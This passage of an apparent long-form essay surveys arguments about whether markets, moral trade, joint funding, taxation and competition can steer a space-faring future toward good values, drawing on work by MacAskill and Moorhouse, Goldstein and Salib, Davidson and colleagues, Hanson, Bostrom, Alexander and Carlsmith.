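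Edelman and colleagues describe how a gap between what people buy and what is good for them can open without anyone intending it. People join a social network because they want meaningful connections. The network's managers can't observe that, so they track daily users. Advertisers pay for views, and investors look at quarterly revenue. Each group may be responding sensibly to the figures it has, even as users spend hours scrolling in a way they wouldn't defend. Conversational AI assistants make the gap harder to detect. After a long conversation, a user may be satisfied because the AI correctly identified what she wanted, or because it suggested something and she went along with it.

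Edelman and colleagues blame part of the problem on how economists and AI developers record what people care about. A list of preferences ranks options without giving reasons. It can show that one group puts free speech above content moderation and another does the reverse, but not that the first group thinks open debate helps people find the truth. The disagreement then looks like a difference in taste, with no recorded reasons to argue about. Written statements of principle have little structure. An instruction that an AI should be helpful, for example, doesn't settle whether it should give a student the answers to a take-home exam.

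They propose "thick models of value", which would restrict what can count as a value and record how values fit together, while leaving people to decide which values to hold. A model might include only aims that someone thinks are part of living well and exclude aims, such as getting rich, that are merely means to something else. It might require a value to have a basis in people's actual practices, or to be useful across many situations. Or it might record when a person has replaced one value with another she considers better, to help distinguish a change of mind from manipulation.

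The most developed example comes from Oliver Klingefjord and colleagues, some of whom also worked on *Full-Stack Alignment*. In their method, an AI interviewer asks people how ChatGPT should respond to hard cases, such as a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. It asks what they would pay attention to in choosing their words, such as whether the reply was kind or supportive. People who disagree about abortion can give similar answers, whereas a survey of preferences would divide them over what she should do, and an open question might produce slogans.

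Edelman and colleagues admit that thick models are still mostly theoretical. Someone also has to decide which wants are addictions or passing fads, and a company or government with that power could dismiss wants it found inconvenient. Edelman and colleagues compare their models to a grammar, which limits the form of sentences but not what people say with them. But a rule that excludes wealth as an aim does limit content, because some people simply want to be rich. A better record of people's values also wouldn't give a company any reason to serve those values if endless scrolling made more money. This is why Edelman and colleagues want to change institutions as well as AI, though a tax or a law would still have to give the company that reason.

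### Can selfish people reach a very good future?

Goldstein and Salib think markets promote social welfare even when the people in them are selfish and unethical. Their arguments about efficiency and innovation don't assume that buyers or sellers are kind. They explicitly disagree with the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who assumes that a good future is possible only if at least some power belongs to agents who are trying to make things good. They also suggest that value lock-in, in which the world permanently adopts one set of values early on, may not prevent the best futures available, as long as markets are efficient and democracies govern them well.

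In the Forethought essay, MacAskill and Moorhouse take the opposite view of very good futures. They think only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value, so reaching one without trying would be an extraordinary coincidence. Such coincidences sometimes have explanations. Evolution produced wings more than once without anyone aiming at flight. Adam Smith observed that bakers provide dinner out of self-interest, and over the centuries people who mostly wanted money for themselves and their families made the whole world richer. So MacAskill and Moorhouse ask whether something similar could connect what is good for each person with what is good overall.

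What people buy might track what is good if the value of a future is the total of everyone's welfare and if people who have the best experiences can recognise how good they are. Selfish people might then all seek out the same experiences and so produce a nearly ideal world. But the best experiences might be possible only for minds very different from ours. A person might be unable to have them and remain the same person, just as a bat can't know what it is like to be human and remain a bat. People would then have no selfish reason to create them.

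Without those assumptions, they see several ways for self-interest to fall short. People might create too few happy new lives, since doing so wouldn't benefit them, and might create miserable digital servants because they would benefit from having them. They might neglect nature and beauty if these have value apart from being good for anyone. They might not even want what is best for themselves. For example, even if pleasure is all that matters, a person may refuse to be turned into a machine for feeling it. The growth of wealth is a poor model for any of this, since nearly everyone can see why money is useful, but what is ultimately good is much less obvious.

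Selfish people would still produce some good things by accident. Knowledge, for example, may be valuable in itself, and almost anyone with a plan needs some of it. But MacAskill and Moorhouse expect people who want knowledge only as a means to produce less of it than people who value it for itself. Similarly, someone who buys books because being well read is useful will own fewer than someone who wants as many books as possible.

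MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that generosity from the rich will direct most resources to good ends. They see some force in the argument that the rich will run out of selfish things to buy and turn to helping others, since a tenth house adds less to a person's life than the first. But they estimate that the world's billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would bring in $800 billion a year at a 5 per cent return, and that they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6 per cent of that income. Some selfish wants are also linear, which in economics means that each further unit of resources is worth as much as the last. For example, someone who wants more shrines to himself than his rival has could keep building them across any number of galaxies.

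The disagreement depends largely on what welfare is. If welfare is getting what one wants, an efficient market of selfish people comes close to producing it by definition, at least when bids are fair and sellers don't change what buyers want. If welfare is something else, value lock-in is more worrying, as Goldstein and Salib concede.

But AI makes it harder to defend markets on the grounds that they satisfy preferences. More preferences can be satisfied either by giving people more of what they want or by getting them to want what is cheap. Changing what people want is slow and unreliable today, but digital minds could be designed with cheap preferences from the start. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine minds that willingly serve others, never complain and even enjoy it. If welfare is just satisfied preferences, a company that filled a galaxy with such minds would have created a great deal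 of welfare. Anyone who thinks something has gone wrong in that case must accept that it matters which preferences people have, and an efficient market does not ensure that those preferences are good.

Goldstein and Salib also reply that free societies improve their values through argument. A man who wants to protect his beliefs from unwelcome truths can retreat to the desert, but he may die there without followers. To win followers, he has to talk to people, and any of them might change his mind. Goldstein and Salib say better values should spread if open discussion favours true beliefs over merely catchy ones. AI that is skilled at persuasion could make that condition less likely to hold.

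Even if the condition holds, this mechanism works only if some people care about finding out what is good and act on what they learn. That is much closer to Carlsmith's assumption than to a market of purely selfish traders. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that a minority of such people might be enough, if they could bargain with the rest.

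## Paying for moral aims by trade and by joint funding

A small group that cares about doing good might achieve a lot by bargaining with everyone else. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare such a group to a multimillionaire who wants every known Roman coin with a portrait of Julius Caesar. Museums and a few sentimental owners refuse to sell, but he may still acquire most of the coins with a tiny fraction of the world's wealth, because most owners would rather have his money. Moral aims that cost other people little could succeed in the same way. For example, if treating digital minds well cost their owners very little, a minority who cared about those minds could pay for better treatment.

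People can pay for a moral aim by trading with those who don't share it or by pooling money with those who do. The fourth premise is that people who share a value can pool money to pay for it, but pooling would matter less if trade alone could pay for most moral aims.

### Trades between people who disagree

In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) imagines two friends. Victoria is a vegetarian because of how farms treat animals, and she gives about $100 a year to charities that fight poverty. Paul gives a tenth of his income to such charities and thinks animals don't matter morally. They agree that Victoria will give 1 per cent of her income to fight poverty and Paul will stop eating meat. Paul thinks several hundred dollars a year for the poor is well worth a small inconvenience, and Victoria roughly doubles her effect on animal suffering. Both think the world is now better, though neither has changed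 the other's mind.

A moral trade is an exchange that makes the world better by each party's own moral values. (Ord uses the term a little more broadly, to include a vegetarian who simply pays someone to give up meat.) Even opponents can make one. Suppose Rebecca is about to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun rights and Christopher is about to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun control. Their gifts would largely cancel out, so both might prefer to give the $2,000 to Oxfam. This can be true even if they disagree about how good the campaigns are. If each thinks their own side is twice as effective as the other, each will value the two gifts together at $500 for their own side. Both will then prefer Oxfam if they think a dollar there does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar to their own side.

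Such trades are rare. In the US presidential elections of 2000 and 2004, websites helped voters in different states swap votes. In 2000, for example, a Ralph Nader supporter in a closely fought state could vote for Al Gore in exchange for a Gore supporter in a safe state voting for Nader. An appeals court later ruled that the First Amendment protects honest swaps that involve no money. In 2012, a site called Repledge planned to pair donations intended for the two main parties and send the money to charities instead, but it closed before anyone could trade, probably because of unresolved questions about election law.

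Ord thinks the main obstacle is trust. Victoria needs factual trust that Paul isn't eating meat when she is away, and counterfactual trust that he wouldn't have given it up anyway. A greengrocer's customer can be sure the vegetables weren't going to be free, but even Paul may not know whether he would have kept eating meat next year without the deal.

AI could make it much easier to check whether people keep their promises. It would help less with counterfactual trust, because Paul has a reason to hide any plan to become a vegetarian anyway, just as a seller has a reason to hide the lowest price she would accept. Some people might even start eating meat in the hope that someone will pay them to stop. Ord doubts that this would make moral trade harmful overall, since people would stop making offers that encouraged bad behaviour, but he accepts that it could cancel much of the benefit.

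### Dividing the galaxies

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect much larger gains if people settle space. Suppose most people want a future that is wonderful by common-sense standards, while a minority of utilitarians want as much happiness as possible. If the majority takes the Milky Way and the minority takes every other reachable galaxy, both could get nearly everything they want. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* gives a similar example in which environmentalists keep the Earth.

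This works because the majority soon has enough. Groups can also gain by trading if one wants its resources sooner, or if one is more willing to gamble on distant galaxies that aliens may already have settled. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse describes the hope that each side can give the other what it values at little loss to its own aims, but adds that this hope may be less well founded than it first appears.

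The easy bargains disappear if both sides have linear preferences, meaning that each values gaining or losing a galaxy the same however many it already has. If they are also equally patient and don't care which galaxies they own, dividing the galaxies differently can't help both of them.

They could still look for a hybrid good, a single use of resources that nearly satisfies both views. If one side values bliss and the other values wisdom, for example, they might create a society that is both blissful and wise. Suppose each side owns one galaxy, and a galaxy used for the hybrid achieves a share *a* of the most it could be worth on the first view and a share *b* on the second. If they use both galaxies for the hybrid, they get 2*a* and 2*b*, compared with 1 each if they don't trade. Even a perfect hybrid would therefore only double what each side gets. If the hybrid achieved 40 per cent on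 each view, each side would get only 0.8 and would do better not to trade.

Doubling is the limit for both sides only because they start with equal resources. If one side started with 1 per cent of the resources, a perfect hybrid could give it 100 times as much of what it values, but could give the other side only about 1 per cent more. Whatever each side owns, a hybrid can't help both unless *a* and *b* add up to more than 1, because otherwise they could do at least as well by splitting the resources between their separate aims.

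MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that good hybrids will exist when each side wants something very specific. They also point out that similar views may be harder to combine than different ones. For example, Annie and Bob both care most about worship, but they worship different gods, and no act of worship serves both. Either of them would probably gain more from a trade with Claudia, who cares about the environment, than from one with the other.

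If trade can't help, a moral view gets only the resources its supporters own. MacAskill and Moorhouse guess that altruists will be about ten times as common among people with linear preferences as among people in general. If one person in a thousand is an altruist and wealth is equal, altruists would own about 1 per cent of the wealth held by people with linear preferences. They would also have to agree with one another about what is good.

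### Does it help to have more to share?

Goldstein and Salib reply that this argument treats the total as fixed. One civilisation might specialise in propulsion and another in turning matter into computers. If they traded designs, both could reach more galaxies before the expansion of the universe carried those galaxies out of range, and both could do more with each galaxy. Trade in other inventions would also benefit both sides, as would trade between civilisations with very different abilities, so even people with linear preferences would gain.

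This is a good answer to the claim that trade would stop, but it doesn't help much with the question of which goals resources serve. Suppose two civilisations own equal amounts, and one wants to build shrines to its founder while the other wants to create happy lives. If trade increases the total by 50 per cent and they share the gain equally, there will be 50 per cent more happy lives, which is a real improvement. But half of all resources will still go to shrines. MacAskill and Moorhouse measure a future against the best one possible, and better technology raises that standard too. If benevolent owners had 1 per cent of the resources before, they would have 1 per cent of a larger total afterwards.

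The shares could change if one side captured more of the gains, but being good at propulsion doesn't make a side's aims better. A larger total could also make matters worse. If one side used its resources to create miserable digital servants, for example, 50 per cent more resources would let it create 50 per cent more of them.

### Why threats could undo the gains

In a trade, each side can refuse and be no worse off than before. A threat removes that option. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine that Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. If Alice commits to mistreating large numbers of animals unless Bob pays her, he can either give her resources he would have used well or risk her carrying out the threat. In both cases he would prefer a world without Alice. More reliable contracts may not help, because technology that lets people bind themselves to promises may also let them bind themselves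 to threats.

Even a few threats, if carried out, could do great damage. On many moral views bad things count for more than good ones, and some bad things may also take fewer resources to create. If people used 1 per cent of all resources to carry out threats, and each unit used this way did 100 times as much harm as a unit used well does good, the harm would outweigh all the good that the other 99 per cent could do. Even if nobody carried out a threat, scrupulous people could lose most of their resources by giving in to threats, since they are probably less willing to make their own.

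Courts punish extortion today, and a future legal system might do the same across much larger distances. MacAskill and Moorhouse are unsure whether everyone would accept such a system or whether it would last. They say they haven't studied threats closely, and that little public research exists because writing about threats can make them more likely.

### Things that everyone values a little

The market undercounts even the concern that people already have. In the earlier example of the caged hen, one shopper would pay four cents for the hen's sake, but better housing cost ten. The hen's relief would please everyone who cares about her, whoever buys the egg. If three shoppers each valued it at four cents, it would be worth twelve cents to them together, but the hen would stay in the cage because none of them would pay ten cents alone.

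Better housing for hens, relief of distant poverty and protection of wild places are moral public goods, things many people want for moral reasons, whether or not they benefit themselves. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor, 2026) traces the idea to the economist Milton Friedman, one of the best-known defenders of free markets. Friedman wrote in 1962 that poverty distressed him and that he gained equally from its relief whoever paid for it. People might therefore be willing to give only if everyone else did too. He thought social pressure could bring this about in small communities, but much less easily in large ones.

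The researcher Paul Christiano introduced the term in *Moral public goods*, using the example of a kingdom with a thousand nobles and a million peasants. Suppose that each noble is 10,000 times as rich as a peasant, that welfare rises with the logarithm of wealth, and that a noble cares as much about the peasants' average welfare as about his own. By his own standards, a dollar shared among the peasants does a hundredth as much good as a dollar he keeps. But if all the nobles give a dollar each, the thousand dollars do ten times as much good as the dollar he gives up. He therefore has reason to vote for a tax on all nobles even though he wouldn't give a dollar by himself. Christiano uses this to argue for redistribution by the state.

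### A million owners

Davidson and colleagues apply the same reasoning to space. They imagine a million people who each own a distant galaxy. An owner can fill hers with simulated copies of herself, which nobody else values, or with flourishing civilisations, which everyone values. Everyone has linear preferences, and each owner values a galaxy of her own copies 1,000 times as much as a galaxy of flourishing civilisations.

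In this example, each owner values the private use of her own galaxy at 1,000 and the shared use of any one galaxy at 1. An owner who switches to shared use alone gives up 1,000 and gets 1, so nobody does. If all one million owners switch, each gives up 1,000 and gets 1,000,000. Everyone is then 1,000 times better off by her own standards, without having become less selfish.

The calculation is the same for other numbers. Let there be *N* owners with one galaxy each, and let each value the private use *v* times as much as the shared one. If everyone switches, each owner gives up *v* and gets *N*, so the agreement benefits them all when

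*N* > *v*

Joint funding benefits each contributor only if the number of contributors exceeds the ratio of private to shared value. With only 500 owners in the example, each would give up 1,000 to get 500, so they would be right to refuse.

Unequal ownership, which also distorts bids, can therefore prevent a joint funding agreement even when many people could take part. An owner gains from an agreement to pool everything only if her share of the total is less than 1/*v*, which is 0.1 per cent in the example. Someone who owned half of all the galaxies would lose far more than she gained from such an agreement. Even if everyone else offered everything they had in return, she would give only about a thousandth of her fortune.

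Davidson and colleagues also work through a case with 10 billion people, $100 trillion and a ratio of 5 billion. They add basic goods such as food, which matter a great deal at first and then less and less.

| Who decides | Basic goods | Private uses | Shared uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person who owns everything | $400 | Nearly all of the $100 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion equal owners, each acting alone | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
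| 10 billion equal owners acting together | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

When people act together, each dollar that one of them gives brings in $10 billion. The shared use is then worth twice as much as the private one, and people cut their spending on basic goods from $400 each to $100. Davidson and colleagues don't know what the real ratio will be, but they think a few thousand or a few million is quite plausible and a few billion somewhat plausible. If power ends up with a few hundred owners, they might therefore pay for very little that they all value.

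### Can better contracts stop free-riding?

The million owners all gain from the agreement, but each would gain slightly more by breaking it while the others kept it. The table shows what each choice is worth to one owner.

| Her choice | If everyone else chooses the private use | If everyone else chooses the shared use |
|---|---|---|
| Private use | 1,000 | 1,000,999 |
| Shared use | 1 | 1,000,000 |

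Whatever the others do, she is 999 better off keeping her galaxy for herself. If everyone free-rides like this, each ends up with 1,000 instead of 1,000,000. A gate can keep people who don't pay out of a garden, but nobody can charge a galaxy owner for knowing that distant civilisations are flourishing. The pleasure of having helped is a partial exception, because only contributors get it.

One possible remedy for free-riding is a conditional pledge, which economists call an assurance contract. Each owner promises to contribute if enough others promise too, and nobody pays if too few do. Davidson and colleagues first expected AI to make such deals work, since it could make negotiating easier and promises binding, but they came to think that free-riding would be surprisingly hard to prevent.

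A pledge that requires every signature gives each owner a good reason to sign, because the deal fails without her. But it fails if anyone is confused, stubborn or listed by mistake. If each of a million people has a one in 100,000 chance of not signing, the pledge will succeed about once in 22,000 attempts.

Lowering the requirement to 90 per cent makes the pledge less fragile but brings back free-riding, since an owner can hope that enough others will sign without her. Suppose 1,000 people value a shared use at 1 per cent of a private one, and each decides separately whether to pledge a dollar. If the pledge succeeds, each signer gets $9 of benefit for her dollar. But in the equilibrium where everyone behaves alike, each person signs with about 89.5 per cent probability, and the pledge succeeds only about a third of the time. With 100 million people who value the shared use at 0.1 per cent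 of the private one, it succeeds 99 per cent of the time. If they value it at only 0.001 per cent, it almost never succeeds, even though success would give each signer about $900 of benefit for a dollar.

The organiser could instead choose 900 of the 1,000 people by lot and require all of them to sign. Each would then know that the deal depended on her. But someone who expected a second draw if the first failed would have a reason to refuse and hope to be left out next time. A single mistake would also again stop the deal.

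Foresight Institute's *Dominant Assurance Contracts* presents a more attractive pledge that entrepreneurs could use to provide public goods without relying on charity or government. A dominant assurance contract pays a bonus to everyone who signed if too few people sign. For the four neighbours who lost the garden, the organiser could ask for $26 each and promise $2 to each signer if any neighbour refused. A neighbour who signs gets a garden worth $30 to them for $26 if the others all sign, and $2 if they don't, so signing is better in either case. This could work well in a small group. In a large one, a single refusal would still defeat a pledge that requires every signature. If the organiser requires only 90 per cent of the group to sign, the bonus gives people no reason to sign if they expect the pledge to succeed without them.

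Very capable AI might predict exactly who would sign, letting an organiser include only those people. But this creates a new way to free-ride. Someone who could alter her own values might stop caring about the shared good before the organiser drew up the list, leaving the cost to others. If everyone did this, nobody would pay. The organiser could announce in advance that the deal would include everyone who had ever cared, but people might then rush to change their values before the announcement.

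Davidson and colleagues cite a proof by the economists Tatsuyoshi Saijo and Takehiko Yamato that no voluntary scheme can guarantee that everyone will contribute to a good that nobody can be excluded from. The proof covers only some schemes in which people decide once. Schemes with several rounds, where people can see who has already paid, might do better, but Davidson and colleagues have spent less time looking for those. For now, the fourth premise is fairly safe for small groups and doubtful for large ones, which would gain most.

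### Matching donations

Vitalik Buterin, Zoë Hitzig and Glen Weyl proposed a different approach, quadratic funding, in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods* (2018). They wanted something as responsive as a market that would avoid free-riding. Under their rule, a project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions:

*F* = (√*c*₁ + √*c*₂ + … + √*c*ₙ)²

A sponsor pays the part of a project's funding that contributors don't. If four people give $1 each, the project gets $16, of which the sponsor pays $12. If one person gives $4, the project gets $4 and the sponsor pays nothing, because nobody else has contributed.

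The rule works because, when *N* people give equal amounts, an extra dollar from one of them adds about *N* dollars to the project. An owner deciding alone then faces the same choice the group would face together, and she contributes when *N* is greater than *v*.

But if a million people give $1 each, the project is due $1 trillion under the rule, and the sponsor has to supply all but $1 million of it. *Quadratic Funding and Matching Funds Requirements* (2020) points out that in practice the rule will require more money than the sponsor has. Davidson and colleagues can't see who would provide so much, except a government that collects taxes.

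The rule is also easy to cheat if people can invent contributors. Someone who gives $1 under her own name gets no matching money, but if she splits it among 100 false names, the project gets $100. Cheap copies of digital minds could make this a serious problem. If a government can verify contributors' identities, quadratic funding may therefore be most useful for finding out which shared goods people want, though it wouldn't remove the need for taxes.

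### Taxes and the leader's incentives

A tax prevents free-riding because it is compulsory. A selfish owner in the million-galaxy example would never contribute alone, but she would vote for a law that made all million owners contribute, since it would leave her 1,000 times better off. This is why Davidson and colleagues want both widely spread power and governments that can tax. They think too few shared goods would be funded if owners had complete control of their property, or if there were millions of independent states. This is a much bigger problem for Max More's market order, in which the law uses force only against violations of rights, than for markets under democratic government.

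Goldstein and Salib use selectorate theory to argue that private favours cost too much when a leader needs many supporters. By this argument, elected leaders have their own reason to provide public goods. Suppose a leader has $1 billion to spend in a country of a million people. She can hand it out to her supporters or spend it on a public good worth $3,000 to each resident. If she needs the support of 500 officers, she can give them $2 million each, and they will prefer the money. If she needs just over half a million voters, she can give them only about $2,000 each, so they will prefer the public good.

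Goldstein and Salib see no obvious reason why this would change in the far future. They note that Davidson and colleagues start from what voters want, whereas selectorate theory starts from a leader who wants to stay in power and may not care about shared goods.

Such a leader will find it harder to win support with moral public goods, because they don't improve her supporters' own lives. If she needs *W* supporters and splits the budget equally among them, each gets 1/*W* of it for private use. A supporter who values private uses *v* times as much as shared ones will prefer the shared use only if *W* is greater than *v*. In a coalition of 50 million voters, supporters would prefer the shared use if *v* were 1,000 or even a million, but not if it were 5 billion. Democracies therefore have good reason to fund roads and research, but less reason to fund aims that voters care about only slightly.

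Voters may also prefer narrower aims to wider ones. Davidson and colleagues imagine a country with a billion nationalists in a world of 10 billion people. Each nationalist values a unit of private use at 1, a unit of benefit to the nation at 0.01, and a unit of benefit that everyone in the world values at 0.0001. If she joins the other nationalists in funding the nation, each unit she gives brings a benefit she values at 10 million. If she joins the whole world in funding what everyone values, each unit brings a benefit she values at only 1 million. She will choose to fund the nation, and governments that answer to national electorates may do the same.

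Majorities can neglect or forbid what minorities value. People in a minority may pay taxes for goods they don't care about while nobody funds the goods they do care about. *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* mentions that most rich countries ban the drug MDMA, although a hedonist might think it one of the best things money can buy. Voluntary contracts would avoid this, since only people who valued a good would have to pay for it. Davidson and colleagues therefore want more research on contracts, even though they currently think government is the best available method. They also suggest that evidential cooperation in large worlds could work without contracts or taxes. In this kind of cooperation, people fund shared goods partly because their choice is evidence that distant agents who reason alike will do so too.

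### When cheaper shared goods wouldn't help

Joint funding works by making shared goods cheaper. If an agreement brings in a million dollars for each dollar a person gives, someone with linear preferences may switch from giving nothing to giving everything. But people may not respond to prices this way. If everyone spends 5 per cent of their income on moral causes whatever those causes cost, such an agreement would leave total moral spending at 5 per cent of income.

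Davidson and colleagues think this describes people today quite well, because donors rarely give a much larger share of their income after learning that some charities achieve far more than others. They also expect linear preferences to become more important as people get richer and satisfy their other wants. People with linear preferences may also end up owning more, because they are more willing to trade safe resources nearby for a chance at much larger ones far away. These are reasonable guesses, but nobody has observed people that rich.

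Wide ownership can also reduce spending on shared goods. Suppose there are 10 million galaxies, and everyone wants one for herself before she cares about anything else. A million equal owners will keep a million galaxies and leave 9 million for shared goods, while a dictator will keep one and leave 9,999,999. With other kinds of diminishing returns, such as welfare that rises with the square root of spending, a dictator funds more shared goods than a million people who act separately, but less than a million who act together. These comparisons favor the dictator as much as they do only because they assume that he values the same shared goods as everyone else.

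Joint funding can also pay for things that aren't worth having. Davidson and colleagues argue that if it works, what people's shared aims are may matter more than how much people care about them. A million owners who each cared slightly about punishing wrongdoers harshly could, by the same arithmetic, turn a million galaxies into prisons. Davidson and colleagues think such cases will be the exception, because most people's values don't directly oppose one another. A more likely problem is that people will fund what is familiar. They may agree to fill the galaxies with minds like their own even if other kinds of mind could get far more joy or freedom from the same resources.

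## What competition does to values

An owner who spends part of her profits on her ideals may fall behind a rival who reinvests everything. The fifth premise, that competition leaves owners free to act on their values, is true of any single purchase. Whether it stays true for centuries depends on how much it costs to act on those values, how long the competition lasts and whether owners can put off their spending until it ends.

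### Selection without intention

In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), the economist Armen Alchian explained how markets can favour profitable behaviour even if nobody knows how to make a profit. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads they have picked at random, when only one road has petrol stations. Before long, everyone still driving will be on that road. They will have chosen it by luck, though an observer might praise their foresight. In the same way, firms that happen to make a profit survive and grow, whatever their owners were aiming at, and other firms copy them.

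Suppose two owners start with equal fortunes that earn 3 per cent a year. One reinvests everything. The other spends a third of her returns on things that bring her no income, so her fortune grows at only 2 per cent. If growth is continuous, the first fortune is e^(0.01*t*) times the second after *t* years, or about 148 times after 500 years.

| Years | Her fortune compared with its starting value | Rival's fortune compared with hers | Her share of their combined wealth |
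|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.4 times | 2.7 times | 27% |
| 500 | 22,000 times | 148 times | 0.7% |
| 1,000 | 485 million times | 22,000 times | 0.005% |

After 500 years, the spender has 22,000 times as much to spend on her goals as she had at the start. If she wants to feed people, and food is plentiful, her rival's fortune hardly matters. But if both want land or galaxies, he will outbid her for nearly all of them. Selection is therefore most dangerous to values that depend on something in fixed supply.

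Faster growth would speed this up if she kept spending a third of her returns. At ten times the growth rate, the same gap would open in 50 years. (Growth made no difference to the patient and impatient savers described earlier, because each of them consumed a fixed fraction of wealth.)

Alchian also pointed out that a firm needs only positive profits to survive, not the highest possible profits. A firm with loyal customers can give away part of its profit margin as long as no rival can take those customers. Some values, often including honesty, earn a firm at least as much as they cost. Selection works only against values that lower profits, and it works slowly where competition is weak.

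### The fastest colonists

Hanson's *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998) applied similar reasoning to the settlement of space. In his model, colonies grow at oases around stars and then launch seeds to start new colonies around more distant stars. Nobody can travel faster than light or enforce a claim to an unsettled oasis. Colonists may want anything, but only those who keep up the highest sustainable average speed will stay near the frontier. From this and a few weak assumptions about technology, Hanson worked out how long colonists would stay at each oasis, how many seeds they would launch and how far the seeds would fly.

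Even a small difference in speed would be enough to shut a group of colonists out. If one group is 1 per cent slower than another and the stars on their route are five light years apart, the slower group will be a whole star behind after 500 light years. From then on, it will find every star on that route already taken. Faster colonists would also have a reason to use up whatever they found if that helped them launch sooner, which is what the burning in Hanson's title refers to.

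On the Extropians' mailing list, Wei Dai asked whether this pressure would apply only at the borders between regions and leave their interiors almost untouched. Hanson doubted that they would stay that way for long, but said that someone would have to work out a model. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* also assumes that colonists advance in short hops. *Space races*, a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, points out that short hops give selection many generations to act, whereas long-range settlement would involve few. Crossing 100,000 light years takes 20,000 hops of five light years but only ten hops of 10,000 light years.

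Hanson's frontier is not a market, because nobody can own a star before reaching it. If every star already had an owner, and courts protected the owners' claims, the owners could take their time. But Goldstein and Salib are willing to accept a rule that gives a resource to whoever arrives first, and that rule would also reward speed. Suppose two equally matched explorers race for a galaxy worth 100. Each has an even chance of winning, so each would spend up to 50, and together they could use up the galaxy's entire value. Selling the claims before anyone set out would avoid the race, if the losing bidders could be made to respect the result.

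### Workers who can be copied

In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson described an economy run by ems, his word for software copies of particular human brains. High wages can last for years today because it takes about two decades to raise and train another worker, but copying an em takes very little time. If an em costs $1 an hour to run and employers pay $20, anyone who can copy a good worker gains $19 an hour. Copying continues until the wage has fallen almost to the cost of the hardware and energy. An em that spent one hour in ten on anything but work would then cost $1.11 per working hour, and employers would hire a more devoted copy.

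This conclusion depends on copying being cheap and unrestricted. A government that capped the number of copies could keep wages high, but Hanson assumed that governments would not coordinate well enough to do this everywhere.

Low wages alone would not stop owners from acting on their values. In his July 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?*, Carlsmith distinguishes labour from the values that direct it and from the things those values are about. When a mother hires a guard to protect her children, the guard does the work, but its purpose comes from her love for them. If ems earned subsistence wages, large profits would go to the owners of the land, hardware and companies, who could spend them on music or on making ems happier. But owners would also compete with one another. Hanson thought the em economy might double every month or so. At that rate, an owner who spent a third of her returns would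 fall behind a rival who reinvested everything by a factor of 148 in less than two years.

Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) considers how competition could change minds themselves. Bostrom suggests that humour, art and play may have helped our ancestors reproduce because they were hard-to-fake signs of ability. If employers could measure ability directly, these activities might no longer be an advantage, and minds that worked all the time would outcompete minds that made time for them. In his most extreme scenario, minds hand over one function after another to standard software modules until nobody is conscious, even though the economy keeps growing.

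Competition might remove consciousness if it takes a lot of resources and minds can plan well without it, but would preserve it if any mind that plans well has to be conscious. Carlsmith thinks that intelligence, consciousness and cooperation might survive even fierce competition because they are useful, although much else that people care about might not.

### Moloch

Scott Alexander gave the most general version of the worry in his essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014). In one of his examples, a thousand fish farms share a lake, and each earns $1,000 a month before pollution costs. Waste from each farm costs every farm $1 a month, and a filter that removes one farm's waste costs $300 a month. If everyone runs a filter, each farm earns $700. If one owner switches hers off, she earns $999 and the others earn $699. She is $299 better off without the filter whatever the others do, but if every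 owner switches theirs off, they all earn nothing.

Alexander thought that when people compete for one thing and can get more of it by giving up another, whoever makes the sacrifice first gains an advantage and the rest have to follow. In the end nobody is ahead and everyone has lost what they gave up. He thought that spare resources, physical limits, the need to please customers and voters, and coordination had kept this from going further, and he feared that technology would weaken most of them.

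Carlsmith objects that the essay blurs two problems. In the first, the fish farmers all prefer the lake with filters, so they would all sign an enforceable agreement to run them. In the second, competition has a winner whose values differ from the losers'. A colonist who only wants to expand has no reason to sign an agreement that slows her down so that others can build concert halls. Better contracts could save the lake, but the colonist would have to be bought off or restrained.

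### Hanson against Bostrom and Alexander

Bostrom argued that in some conditions the only remedy would be a globally coordinated policy to change which kinds of mind do well, for example by taxing those that merely multiply and supporting those that live well. He thought this might require a singleton, a single decision-making authority at the highest level, such as a democratic world government. Alexander hoped that people would build a superintelligent AI with human values and let it overrule competition.

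Hanson largely accepts the outcome he predicts, though he doesn't dispute that coordination could change it. He told the Extropians that nobody can take over evolution in the long run "short of a unified control over the universe" (Hanson 2003), and later wrote that our descendants' behaviour will depend on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era (Hanson 2008). He disagrees with Bostrom and Alexander about how bad the uncoordinated future would be and how serious the drawbacks of preventing it would be.

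He expected most ems to find their lives worth living, even though they would be poor and work hard. He also pointed out that our ancestors would have disliked much about modern life, so our dislike of our descendants' lives is not a reliable sign that those lives are bad. This is a fair point, but taken alone it could be used to excuse any outcome that had survivors, including Bostrom's unconscious economy. An outcome should be judged by whether the surviving minds have lives that are good by some measure other than survival.

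In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi cites two warnings about the dangers of preventing competition. Hanson worries that without rivals, a world government would decay as old firms and software do. The economist Bryan Caplan warns that a worldwide totalitarian state could stagnate without falling behind anyone. Carlsmith takes both dangers seriously. He thinks the best futures would require some limits on competition, at least against values that favour only growth, but he worries about how much power enforcing those limits would take.

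### When competition would leave values alone

Assadi calls a future "evolutionary" if competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. His main historical example is farming. Early farmers were worse nourished and had more diseases than hunter-gatherers, but they got more food from each piece of land, so they outnumbered hunter-gatherers when the two groups fought. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers had to move away, die or take up farming. Nobody chose this for humanity or could have prevented it at the time.

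He gives three conditions that could prevent it from happening again:

- **World government.** A state with a monopoly on force could ban practices that are profitable but unwanted. No state has ever ruled the whole world, and one that lasted a million years before breaking up would still have covered only a small part of the time for which the Earth can support life.
- **Strong coordination.** Independent groups could agree to give up such practices. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya in Turkey prevented overfishing by limiting licences, drawing lots for fishing spots and moving along one spot each day, and they enforced the scheme themselves.
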